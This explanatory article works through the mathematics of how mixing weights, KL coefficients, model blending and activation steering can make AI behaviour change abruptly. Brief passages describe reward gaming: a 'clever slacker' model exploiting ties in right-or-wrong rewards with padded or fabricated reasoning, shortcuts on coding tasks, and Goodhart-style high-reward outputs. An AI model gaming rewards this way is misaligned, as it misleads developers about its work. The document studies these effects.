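# Abrupt changes in behaviour when objectives are mixed or policies are blended

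## What is being varied, and what counts as an abrupt change

Developers determine much of an AI system's behaviour by choosing individual numbers. One number sets how much a chatbot's training rewards helpfulness relative to caution. Another sets how far training can move the model from its starting version, and a third sets the proportions in which two finished models are blended. Developers usually expect a small change in one of these numbers to change behaviour slightly, and often it does. But sometimes the system switches from almost always doing one thing to almost always doing another, over a range so narrow that someone testing only a few values would skip over it.

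The *control parameter* is the number that someone varies. The *behaviour measure* is the quantity plotted against it, such as the rate at which a model refuses requests or the share of coding tasks on which it takes a shortcut. The shape of the curve relating the two is what matters here.

### Policies, rewards and the pull of the starting point

A *policy* is the rule, fixed or probabilistic, that a system uses to choose its next action or output. It is written π(y | x), the probability of output y in situation x. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat whose policy turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and probability 0 otherwise. For a language model, x is the prompt, y is the response, and the policy is the model itself.

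A *reward* is a number r(x, y) that scores an output. In Lambert's thermostat example, the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward, E[r(x, y)]. Nobody can write down the reward for a good chatbot answer so simply, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its scores as the reward.

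More than one policy can earn the highest reward. For example, a thermostat that switches at 69°F may keep the room in the band as well as one that switches at 70°F. Different policies that share the top score are *tied optima*. In *The Policy Cliff*, a mathematical study of how the best policy depends on the reward, Xu (2025) argues that ties are common in language models because many chains of reasoning can reach the same correct answer.

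RLHF starts from a model that already writes well, and too much pursuit of reward can ruin it. Lambert's examples of ruin include repeated text, sudden changes of language and fluent mathematics with wildly wrong answers. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy* π_ref, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

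KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

In words: take responses as often as the new policy produces them, and average the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes each one than the reference policy did. Identical policies score zero. Suppose the reference policy refuses 2% of some class of prompts and the trained policy refuses half of them. Counting only "refuse" and "comply", the divergence is about 1.27. Swap the two policies and it is about 0.60, which is why KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners call it one. Training then maximises

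E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is the *KL coefficient*. A large β holds the model near its starting point and a small β allows more drift. The best policy under this penalty is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β. *Entropy regularisation* is a close relative that needs no reference policy: it adds a bonus for randomness in the policy itself. Xu proves that with such a bonus small changes in reward produce only correspondingly small changes in behaviour, at the price of some reward.

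*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) varied β in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and describes a larger β as stronger pressure to change. Lambert interprets a larger β the opposite way, so anyone comparing curves from different papers should check whether a larger β means more or less pressure to change.

### Five numbers a developer can turn

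When training combines two objectives, A and B, the *mixing weight* w is the share that goes to B:

total reward = (1 − w) · r_A + w · r_B.

Papers often write a coefficient γ in front of the second objective instead. This is equivalent to setting w = γ / (1 + γ), since rescaling the whole total doesn't change which policy is best. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model behind the standard RLHF recipe, was trained with a term of this kind. OpenAI found that RLHF had worsened results on public language benchmarks, and added a reward for ordinary text prediction to fix this.

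The KL coefficient β is another such number, as is the share of one kind of example in the training data. Lambert reports that one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model used roughly three-quarters reasoning problems and one-quarter general queries.

The mixing weight, KL coefficient and data share all take effect through training, so each point on the curve requires another training run. Pollanen tried thirteen values of β on each model family, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same base model. That is a good number for this kind of work, but still few for tracing a curve. Training is also random, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs at the same setting can produce different models.

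The remaining two settings work on finished models. Someone with two trained models can blend them in a chosen share s. *Weight interpolation* averages their parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that training has set: θ = (1 − s) · θ_A + s · θ_B. By 2026, according to Lambert, the recipes for leading models could include training specialists and merging their weights, as Cohere did for its Command A. The alternative is to average output probabilities:

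π(y | x) = (1 − s) · π_A(y | x) + s · π_B(y | x).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses a toy model of this form, with any number of component policies. If y is a whole response, blending two models is equivalent to randomly choosing which one answers each prompt, so the refusal rate is the weighted average of the two models' refusal rates. Averaging their parameters doesn't guarantee this, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

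*Steering strength* is the setting that leaves the parameters unchanged. While a model runs, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, its activations h. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies the common method, in which an experimenter runs the model on prompts that show a wanted concept and on prompts that show its opposite, then subtracts the second average activation from the first to get a direction v. During use, a multiple of v is added to the activations, h ← h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Sweeping α or s only requires generating outputs, so an experimenter can use a fine grid.

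### Four shapes of response

If a hypothetical system's refusal rate depends on a control parameter c, four quite different things could happen as c goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

| c | Proportional | Steep crossover | Jump | Jump with hysteresis, c rising | Jump with hysteresis, c falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.49 | 49% | 40% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
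| 0.51 | 51% | 60% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A *proportional* response changes in proportion to c. A *steep crossover* is continuous, but nearly all of the change happens within a narrow range of c. A *jump* is a discontinuity, where behaviour on the two sides differs by a fixed amount, however small the change in c. The *threshold* is the value of c at which a jump occurs or a crossover reaches its midpoint, which is 0.5 in both cases here.

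The crossover and the jump give identical refusal rates at c = 0.4 and c = 0.6. They differ only close to the threshold, so a sweep in steps of 0.2 would miss the difference, and a finer grid is the natural first test. The difference matters to developers because only a crossover has a setting that gives 50% refusals, though that setting may be hard to find and hold.

With *hysteresis*, the threshold is different when the control parameter rises than when it falls. In the invented system, it is between 0.6 and 0.7 on the way up and between 0.3 and 0.4 on the way down. At values of c between the two thresholds, the behaviour depends on the system's history. If a developer triggers the change by raising c too far, returning c to its earlier value within this range does not restore the earlier behaviour.

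Hysteresis can appear only if something carries over from one setting to the next, as when one model keeps training while the setting changes. It cannot appear in a sweep that trains a fresh copy of the base model at every value, or in a steered model, which returns to its original behaviour once α goes back to zero. Pollanen uses the word for path dependence, which is weaker than having two thresholds. Models trained first at β = 0.02 and then at β = 0.01 ended up different from models trained at 0.01 throughout. However, the models trained at both values also had twice as many training steps, which may have contributed to the difference.

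Whether a model changes abruptly or smoothly depends on which control parameter is varied and how behaviour is measured. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) measured how far two steering settings shifted one model's internal representations. Raising a scaling factor had nearly its full effect at once, while increasing the number of steered layers shifted the representations smoothly.

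### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Many steep crossovers simply reflect how probability depends on log-odds. If one behaviour has probability p and its alternative has probability 1 − p, the *log-odds* are z = log [ p / (1 − p) ]. Solving for p gives the *logistic curve*, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Log-odds of −4, 0 and +4 correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 50% and 98%.

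Suppose a control parameter increases the log-odds at a steady rate. Moving from −8 to −4 raises the probability from about 0.03% to 2%, which is too small a change to notice on an ordinary plot. The next two steps of the same size each raise it by about 48 percentage points, and then the curve flattens again. The graph is a straight line on a log-odds scale but looks like an abrupt jump on a probability scale. The crossover in the table comes from such a line, z = 40 · (c − 0.5).

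An abrupt change in a probability is not by itself evidence that anything inside the model changed abruptly. The flat parts of the curve can also hide large relative changes. Between log-odds of −8 and −4, the behaviour became more than fifty times as common. For a dangerous behaviour in a system with millions of users, that increase may matter more than the steep part of the curve.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log-odds of one concept over another as the sum of a linear function of steering strength, a constant, and a term for the number of examples in the prompt. The threshold is where this sum equals zero. The effect of steering need not be linear, though. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the probabilities of most individual words rise to a peak and then fall as steering strength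 increases.

The slope of the line determines how narrow the crossover is. If z = k · (c − c₀), where c₀ is the threshold, the probability goes from 2% to 98% over a range of about 8/k. That range is 0.2 when k = 40 and 0.02 when k = 400, which would look like a jump in most sweeps. A true jump is the limit as k grows without bound.

### Turning a setting or watching training proceed

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a separate body of research on sudden changes that occur while a single model trains, or between smaller and larger models. In one well-studied case, induction heads, which are parts of a network that let it continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, form within a narrow window of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments). In *grokking*, a model fits its training examples early but begins to get new examples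 right only much later, and rather suddenly. These studies vary training time or scale rather than the objective or the blend, so a developer cannot infer from them what happens when a mixing weight goes from 0.4 to 0.5.

The toy mixture of policies can behave very differently depending on whether a person or training sets the shares. If a person sets them, the average reward is the weighted average of the components' rewards. If training sets them by following the gradient of reward, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that the share of every component with less than the top reward shrinks towards zero. When two components tie for the top reward, the one that started with the larger share pulls steadily further ahead.

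The two kinds of change can also be confused. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained agents to reach a goal under different values of a mixing parameter and of a discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. Within a single run, the policy often stayed the same for a long time and then changed abruptly to a better strategy, and which stages appeared depended strongly on the two settings. An experimenter who stops every run after the same number of steps may therefore see a sharp change along the mixing axis only because some runs had switched to the better strategy by then and others had not.

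### What "phase transition" means, and how loosely people use it

The term "phase transition" comes from physics. When water boils into vapour, its density drops abruptly, even though the forces between its molecules vary smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts how the term came to be used for neural networks, with training time, learning rate or model size taking the place of temperature.

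In the strict sense, a phase transition requires more than a steep change. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how one component of language models forms as training data grows, explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. The logistic curve shows why. When two states compete, the log-odds of one over the other equal its advantage multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the system. This factor corresponds to k, so the crossover narrows as the system grows and becomes a jump only at infinite size. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, a quantity is zero up to the threshold and then grows from zero without a gap, as magnetisation does in cooling iron. A continuous transition is not a jump by the definitions used here.

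The distinction affects whether a change can be detected in advance. Fluctuations grow near a continuous transition, and an observer can in principle detect them before it happens. Before a first-order transition, the old state can stay stable right up to the switch, and there may be no warning sign in the quantity being measured.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, would reserve the term "phase transition" for cases where a measurable quantity tied to the mechanism changes more sharply as the network, data or computing power grows. Others use the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that they are discontinuous, and Pollanen says that the physics vocabulary is "not a thermodynamic assertion". A machine-learning paper with "phase transition" in its title will therefore show a steep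 curve, but not necessarily a jump.

Exact maximisation can produce a true jump even in a finite system. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring option switches outright from one option to another where their scores cross, however small the difference between the scores on either side.

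## The mathematics of reward weights: why the best policy can jump

A mixing weight makes such crossings easy to locate, because the score of any fixed policy is a straight line in w. Call the average total reward that a policy π collects its *return*, with J_A(π) for objective A and J_B(π) for objective B. Changing w changes the score of each output but not how often π produces it, so the combined return is

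J_w(π) = (1 − w) · J_A(π) + w · J_B(π).

Plotted against w, this runs straight from J_A(π) at w = 0 to J_B(π) at w = 1. Each policy has its own line, and the best achievable return at any w is the height of the highest line there:

V*(w) = max over π of J_w(π).

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface as piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight segments whose slope increases at each breakpoint. A single line is highest along each segment, so the same policy stays best there. At a breakpoint, another line becomes the highest, so the best policy changes abruptly.

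The number of segments is finite whenever the environment has finitely many states and actions. For every weight, some deterministic policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as any random one, and only finitely many such policies exist. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length meets this condition, although it has an enormous number of possible policies. Many of them are not best at any weight. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls a set that contains a best policy for every weight a *convex coverage set*, and notes that it can be quite small.

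Both policies earn the same combined return at a breakpoint, so V* has a kink there but no step. A developer who plots only the combined reward can easily miss the change, which appears in the separate returns on A and B. As w rises, the best policy's return on B never falls and its return on A never rises. The exact optimum depends only on the current w, so any hysteresis has to come from the training process.

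### Policies as points, reward as a direction

The same result can be shown geometrically by plotting each policy as a point, with its return on A on the horizontal axis and its return on B on the vertical axis. The weights form an arrow (1 − w, w), and the best policy is the point farthest in the arrow's direction. As w goes from 0 to 1, the arrow swings from the A axis to the B axis. The farthest point stays the same over a range of angles, then switches to a different corner of the set of points.

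The 2014 survey has a mining example that fits this description. Each policy yields an expected quantity of each of several minerals, and the weights are the day's prices. A small price change usually leaves the best site unchanged, but occasionally it makes another site the best.

Suppose a specialist in objective A has returns (10, 0) on A and B, a compromise policy has (7, 7), and a specialist in B has (0, 10). With weight 1 − w on A and w on B, their combined returns are 10(1 − w), 7 and 10w. The A-specialist is best below w = 0.3, where 10(1 − w) = 7. The compromise is best from there to w = 0.7, where 10w = 7, and the B-specialist is best above 0.7.

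If the compromise is weaker, with returns (4, 4), its combined return is 4 at every weight. The better of the two specialists always has a combined return of at least 5, so the compromise is never the best policy, and the best policy switches from one specialist to the other at w = 0.5. At that weight, the return on A drops from 10 to 0 while the combined return stays at 5.

| w | (10, 0) | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) |
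|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

A compromise of (c, c) wins at some weights only if c exceeds 5, and the range where it wins has width c/5 − 1. At c = 5.1, that range is 0.49 to 0.51. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would probably record at most one odd point in it, which a developer might well dismiss as noise.

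### Compromises that no weight selects

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The (4, 4) policy is on the front because each specialist does worse on one objective. But it lies in a dent, on the inner side of the straight line joining the specialists, so one of the specialists always has a higher weighted score, however the weight is split between the two objectives. A front with such dents is *non-convex*.

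Engineers met this problem long before language models. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examined the use of weighted sums to trace the Pareto front, then a standard technique in design problems. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) argued that the technique has "fundamental limitations" in reinforcement learning too, and supplied three test environments with known fronts. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) reported that functions that combine several rewards into one often approximate the front poorly.

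The Deep Sea Treasure environment shows how much a weighted sum can miss. An agent steers a submarine across a 10-by-11 grid containing ten treasures, which are worth more the farther they lie from the start. Its two objectives are a valuable treasure and a short trip. The best route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, but the front is concave throughout. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents with weights spanning 0 to 1. They measured the area that the resulting policies covered relative to a poor reference outcome of 25 steps and no treasure.

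The weighted sum scored an average of 762. In the standard version of the environment, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, and the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps. Those two alone would score 6 × 124 + 18 × 1 = 762, which suggests the weighted sum found only these two extremes.

Van Moffaert and colleagues compared it with a *Chebyshev* score, which is a policy's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The best policy is the one with the smallest score. The Chebyshev method averaged 938. In the three-policy example, with an ideal point of (10, 10), it selects (4, 4) for all w between 0.375 and 0.625. This restores the missing compromise, but the best policy still jumps at both ends of that range.

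Tossing a coin between the two specialists averages (5, 5), so giving up (4, 4) loses nothing on average. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar example with three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third on both objectives, provided that a reward one step later is worth more than half as much as a reward now. But the average hides a difference in behaviour. A system that treats half its users in one extreme way and half in the other is hardly moderate, and the survey notes that a coin toss may be inappropriate for choosing a patient's treatment. No weight singles out the coin toss either, because at w = 0.5 every split between the specialists ties, from 0% to 100%, and at any other weight one specialist wins alone.

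This becomes a serious obstacle when a task requires a particular split. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem exactly.

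Suppose a developer tries to produce this behaviour with a weighted reward of 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to R0 at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays at R1 forever, and likewise for λ₂ and R2. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so the intended policy is optimal but so is every other policy, and no fixed weighting makes the intended policy the only optimal one.

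Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that at the ideal weights, the best value of the weighted problem equals that of the constrained problem, but knowing those weights still doesn't reveal the policy. A weighted reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas constrained problems often need a random one, and both can be optimal at the same weights only if they earn the same weighted reward. They propose adjusting the weights while the agent operates, raising λ₁ when the agent has spent too little time at R1 and lowering it when it has spent enough. The agent then switches between policies that are each wrong on their own, but its time at R1 averages out to a third.

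Some fronts avoid all of this. Suppose that the policies form a continuous family, indexed by a number x from 0 to 1, such as how cautiously a vehicle drives, with returns

J_A = 10(1 − x) + h · x(1 − x) and J_B = 10x + h · x(1 − x).

h measures how far the front bulges outward between the two extremes. Setting the derivative of the combined return to zero gives x = 0.5 + 10(w − 0.5)/h, limited to values between 0 and 1, so the best policy moves from one extreme to the other as w changes by h/10. With h = 10, behaviour changes in proportion to w from 0 to 1. With h = 1, the entire change happens between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55. When h is 0 or negative, the best policy jumps between the extremes. How abruptly behaviour changes therefore depends on the trade-offs available in the environment, which a developer seldom knows beforehand.

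### Tied optima and *The Policy Cliff*

At every breakpoint, two or more policies tie for best. Xu builds on this to give a general theory of any small change to a reward, including a change in a mixing weight. Xu traces the effect of the change from the reward to the value of each action, then to the set of best actions, and finally to the policy.

The value Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with rewards multiplied by a *discount factor* γ below 1 for each step of delay. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε, their optimal values never differ by more than ε/(1 − γ), because a difference of ε at every step adds up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …). Optimal values are therefore continuous in the reward.

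The set of best actions is less stable. It is *upper hemicontinuous*, which means that if a sequence of rewards converges and the best actions chosen for those rewards also converge, the limiting action is among the best for the limiting reward. A tiny change in reward therefore can't make a clearly bad action optimal, but it can make an optimal action stop being optimal. In the example with (4, 4), both specialists are in the set at w = 0.5, but only one remains at w = 0.501.

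A policy has to pick from this set, and a tie makes the pick discontinuous. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied action by ε and deriving a reward function that produces those values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, so an arbitrarily small change can make any one of the tied actions the only best one. Choosing uniformly at random among m tied actions does not remove the discontinuity. When one of them becomes the only best action, the policy moves by (m − 1)/m in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. The move is 0.5 with two tied actions and 0.99 with a hundred. Conversely, if the best action is unique everywhere and stays unique under all small changes of reward, the best policy is continuous. With a finite vocabulary, this means that small changes of reward don't change the policy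 at all.

Right-or-wrong rewards produce many such ties. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct answer earns the same reward whether its reasoning is brief, rambling or fabricated after a guess, and whether or not it follows the requested format. Xu uses the term "clever slacker" for a model that takes advantage of this. Its policy is optimal for the training reward but worse than it needs to be for the reward the developer had in mind.

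With a penalty of ε per token, the shortest correct response becomes the single best one as soon as ε is above zero, whereas the longest would be best if ε were slightly negative. The best policy therefore jumps at ε = 0, and the size of the jump does not depend on the size of ε. One training scheme that Xu discusses penalises each token of deviation from a requested length by only 0.0003. Developers can use such tie-breakers deliberately, but an accidental one, such as a reward model's slight bias towards confident prose, would decide between tied responses in the same way.

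Exact ties are probably rarer than near-ties, which move the threshold slightly away from zero. If an extra 500 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, they add 0.01 to the expected reward, and the shorter response scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.00002 per token. A mixing weight breaks a tie only when its two objectives disagree about the responses. Two responses that score equally on both A and B remain tied at every w, so something else in training has to decide between them.

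### How randomness smooths the jump

The bonus in entropy regularisation removes this discontinuity. At every step it equals α · H, where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities and α, unrelated to steering strength, is a constant that the developer chooses. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q now includes future bonuses. Near-ties get near-equal probabilities instead of an outright winner. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂, Xu bounds how far apart the corresponding policies can be in any state:

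total variation ≤ max |R₁ − R₂| / (2α(1 − γ)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the step from rewards to values, as before, and 1/(2α) from the step from values to probabilities.

The guarantee is weak for long outputs. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the constant is 50,000, so the reward change must be smaller than 0.00002. The constant grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and language-model training often uses no discounting (γ = 1).

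A better bound comes from treating a whole response y as a single action. There are then no later steps to discount. If τ is the weight on the entropy of the whole response, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/τ), and the same proof yields

total variation ≤ max |r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y)| / (2τ).

Changing a mixing weight by Δw changes the score of any response by at most D · Δw, where D is the largest gap between r_A and r_B. The policy therefore moves by at most D · Δw / (2τ).

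In the example with two extremes, treat each policy as a single option. The log-odds of the B-specialist over the A-specialist are

z = [10w − 10(1 − w)] / τ = 20(w − 0.5)/τ,

which gives a logistic curve. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 units of log-odds, or about 0.22τ in w. With τ = 1 the switch stretches from 0.39 to 0.61, and with τ = 0.1 from 0.489 to 0.511, which most sweeps would record as a jump. With only the two specialists available, the slope at the midpoint is 5/τ, exactly what the bound allows for D = 10, so no general bound of this form could be tighter.

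Randomness also restores some probability to the compromise policy, (4, 4). At w = 0.5 that probability is about 16% when τ = 1, but only 0.002% when τ = 0.1. Away from the threshold, randomness lowers the average return. With τ = 5 the switch is wider than the whole range of w, and at w = 0, where only A counts, the average return is 7.8 instead of 10. Xu describes the effect on a language model as a blurring of its behaviour, with some probability going to subtly flawed responses that score nearly as well as good ones.

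Entropy rewards variety, so it can move the threshold as well as widen the crossover. If the B-specialist's behaviour has a million times as many equally good phrasings as the A-specialist's, its log-odds rise by log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At τ = 0.1, this moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.43, a shift of more than three times the width of the crossover.

### Exact optima and trained networks

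All of these results describe the best possible policy, which a trained network may not reach. Xu acknowledges that the theory leaves out training dynamics, including the noise from learning on small random batches, and suggests that this noise can push a policy back and forth between nearly tied options. Xu's training runs with slightly altered rewards did produce large shifts, but comparing two settings cannot distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change.

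Incomplete training can also hide a jump. At w = 0.51 the B-specialist earns 5.1 and the A-specialist 4.9, a difference that modest errors in a reward model could outweigh. Even without errors, gradient ascent moves a simple two-option policy from one option to the other in a time inversely proportional to the difference in return, so the switch takes ten times as long at w = 0.51 as at w = 0.6. If every run stops after the same number of steps, the final policies change smoothly with w even where the optimal policy jumps. With noise, individual runs near the threshold may instead end up at either extreme, and averaging them would again give a smooth curve that doesn't describe any single run.

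When the weight changes during training, the policy can lag behind it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a gradient-based learner on their three-place problem while its weights changed. In the stretch they plotted, λ₁ crossed 1 after about 382,000 short episodes, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. λ₁ kept rising in between, so the apparent threshold was higher than the true one. A lag like this in both directions would look like hysteresis, even though the exact optimum has none.

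In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) expect a small change in the reward to usually change the best policy only slightly, with abrupt changes at scattered points. They grant that one can contrive exceptions but say they observed none in practice. Their test environments included a simulated running robot and Ms. Pacman, where neighbouring tasks often call for similar actions. Their expectation is less likely to hold for language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, where enormous numbers of responses earn the same reward.

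## The mathematics of the KL coefficient: smooth in principle, sometimes steep in practice

A KL penalty smooths the best policy much as an entropy bonus does, but it pulls the policy towards the reference policy instead of towards randomness. This creates another kind of threshold. When one output has a higher probability under the reference policy and another has a higher reward, the KL coefficient β determines which of them the best policy is more likely to produce.

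### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

with both sums running over all responses y. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum Z turns it into a policy:

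π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The objective is then J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, so the model loses its variety even if the reward is perfect.

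For any β above zero, π* changes continuously with β. Each exp(r(y)/β) is continuous in β, and so is a sum of finitely many of them. Z is always positive, so dividing by it causes no jump. For the same reasons, π* changes continuously with the rewards, including when a mixing weight changes them. Differentiating the formula shows that the average reward falls at the rate Var(r)/β² as β rises, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current best policy. For a given β, the average reward therefore changes fastest when the policy divides its probability between outputs with very different scores.

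The argument needs a finite number of outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are not very rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Z is then infinite and no best policy exists. A language model with a maximum length has finitely many outputs, but a few enormous scores could have nearly the same effect.

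In physical terms, β acts as a temperature. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a different temperature, the one that controls randomness when a model generates text. It found a marked change at about 0.5, which it describes as a crossover rather than a phase transition.

### Where two outputs swap places

Suppose the reference policy favours output y₁, but y₂ earns a higher reward. Let L be the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference policy, log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂). Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, so the log-odds of y₂ over y₁ under the best policy are

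z = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / β − L.

The two outputs are equally likely when z = 0, which happens at

β* = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / L.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derived this condition and tested it in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One high-scoring output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a swap at β* = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. They trained a policy for 3,000 steps at each of several values of β. The policy trained at 0.15 gave more probability to the output with the lower reward, while the one trained at 0.10 gave more to the output with the higher reward.

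If the reference policy gives both outputs the same probability, L is zero and there is no swap. The higher-scoring output is more likely at every β, but how much more likely depends heavily on β. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value of β they describe as commonly used. The higher-scoring output is then e^100 times as likely as the other, or more than 2.6 × 10^43 times. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

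To see how abrupt a swap is, substitute β* into the log-odds:

z = L · (β*/β − 1).

In the simulated example, where L = 1.9, the change is gentle. As β falls from 0.15 to 0.10, y₂'s share of the two outputs' combined probability rises from about 44% to 65%. With a larger L, the same swap happens over a much narrower range of β. The share is 10% (log-odds of −2.2) at β = β*/(1 − 2.2/L) and 90% (log-odds of +2.2) at β = β*/(1 + 2.2/L).

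| L | β at which y₂ has 10% | β at which y₂ has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | none (its share is never below 13%) | 0.46 β* |
| 10 | 1.28 β* | 0.82 β* |
| 100 | 1.022 β* | 0.979 β* |
| 1,000 | 1.002 β* | 0.998 β* |

At L = 100, nearly the whole change happens within about 2% of β* on either side. Sweeps rarely come close to that resolution. In a language-model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues tried β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.1. Even the smallest step on that grid multiplies β by 1.5, so a crossover at L = 100 would look exactly like a jump.

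A larger L moves the threshold in the mixing weight w but leaves the switch equally sharp. Take the two specialists from the earlier example, with returns (10, 0) and (0, 10), and suppose the reference policy favours the A-specialist by log-odds of L. The log-odds of the B-specialist are then 20(w − 0.5)/β − L, so the threshold is w = 0.5 + βL/20. With β = 0.1, raising L from 0 to 20 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, but the B-specialist's probability still rises from 10% to 90% over a change of 0.022 in w. At L = 100, the two specialists become equally likely only at w = 1, where objective A has no weight.

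### Long outputs and groups of outputs

The log-probabilities of two whole texts often differ by 100 or more. A language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of its log-probabilities for each token, so it becomes more negative as the text gets longer. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that in a long generated text, the average negative log-probability per token is close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. If that entropy is 1 in natural-log units, a typical 500-token answer has a log-probability of about −500 and a typical 600-token answer about −600, a gap of about 100.

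Unusual texts can be far less likely. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best 133-token sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2, or roughly −10 per token.

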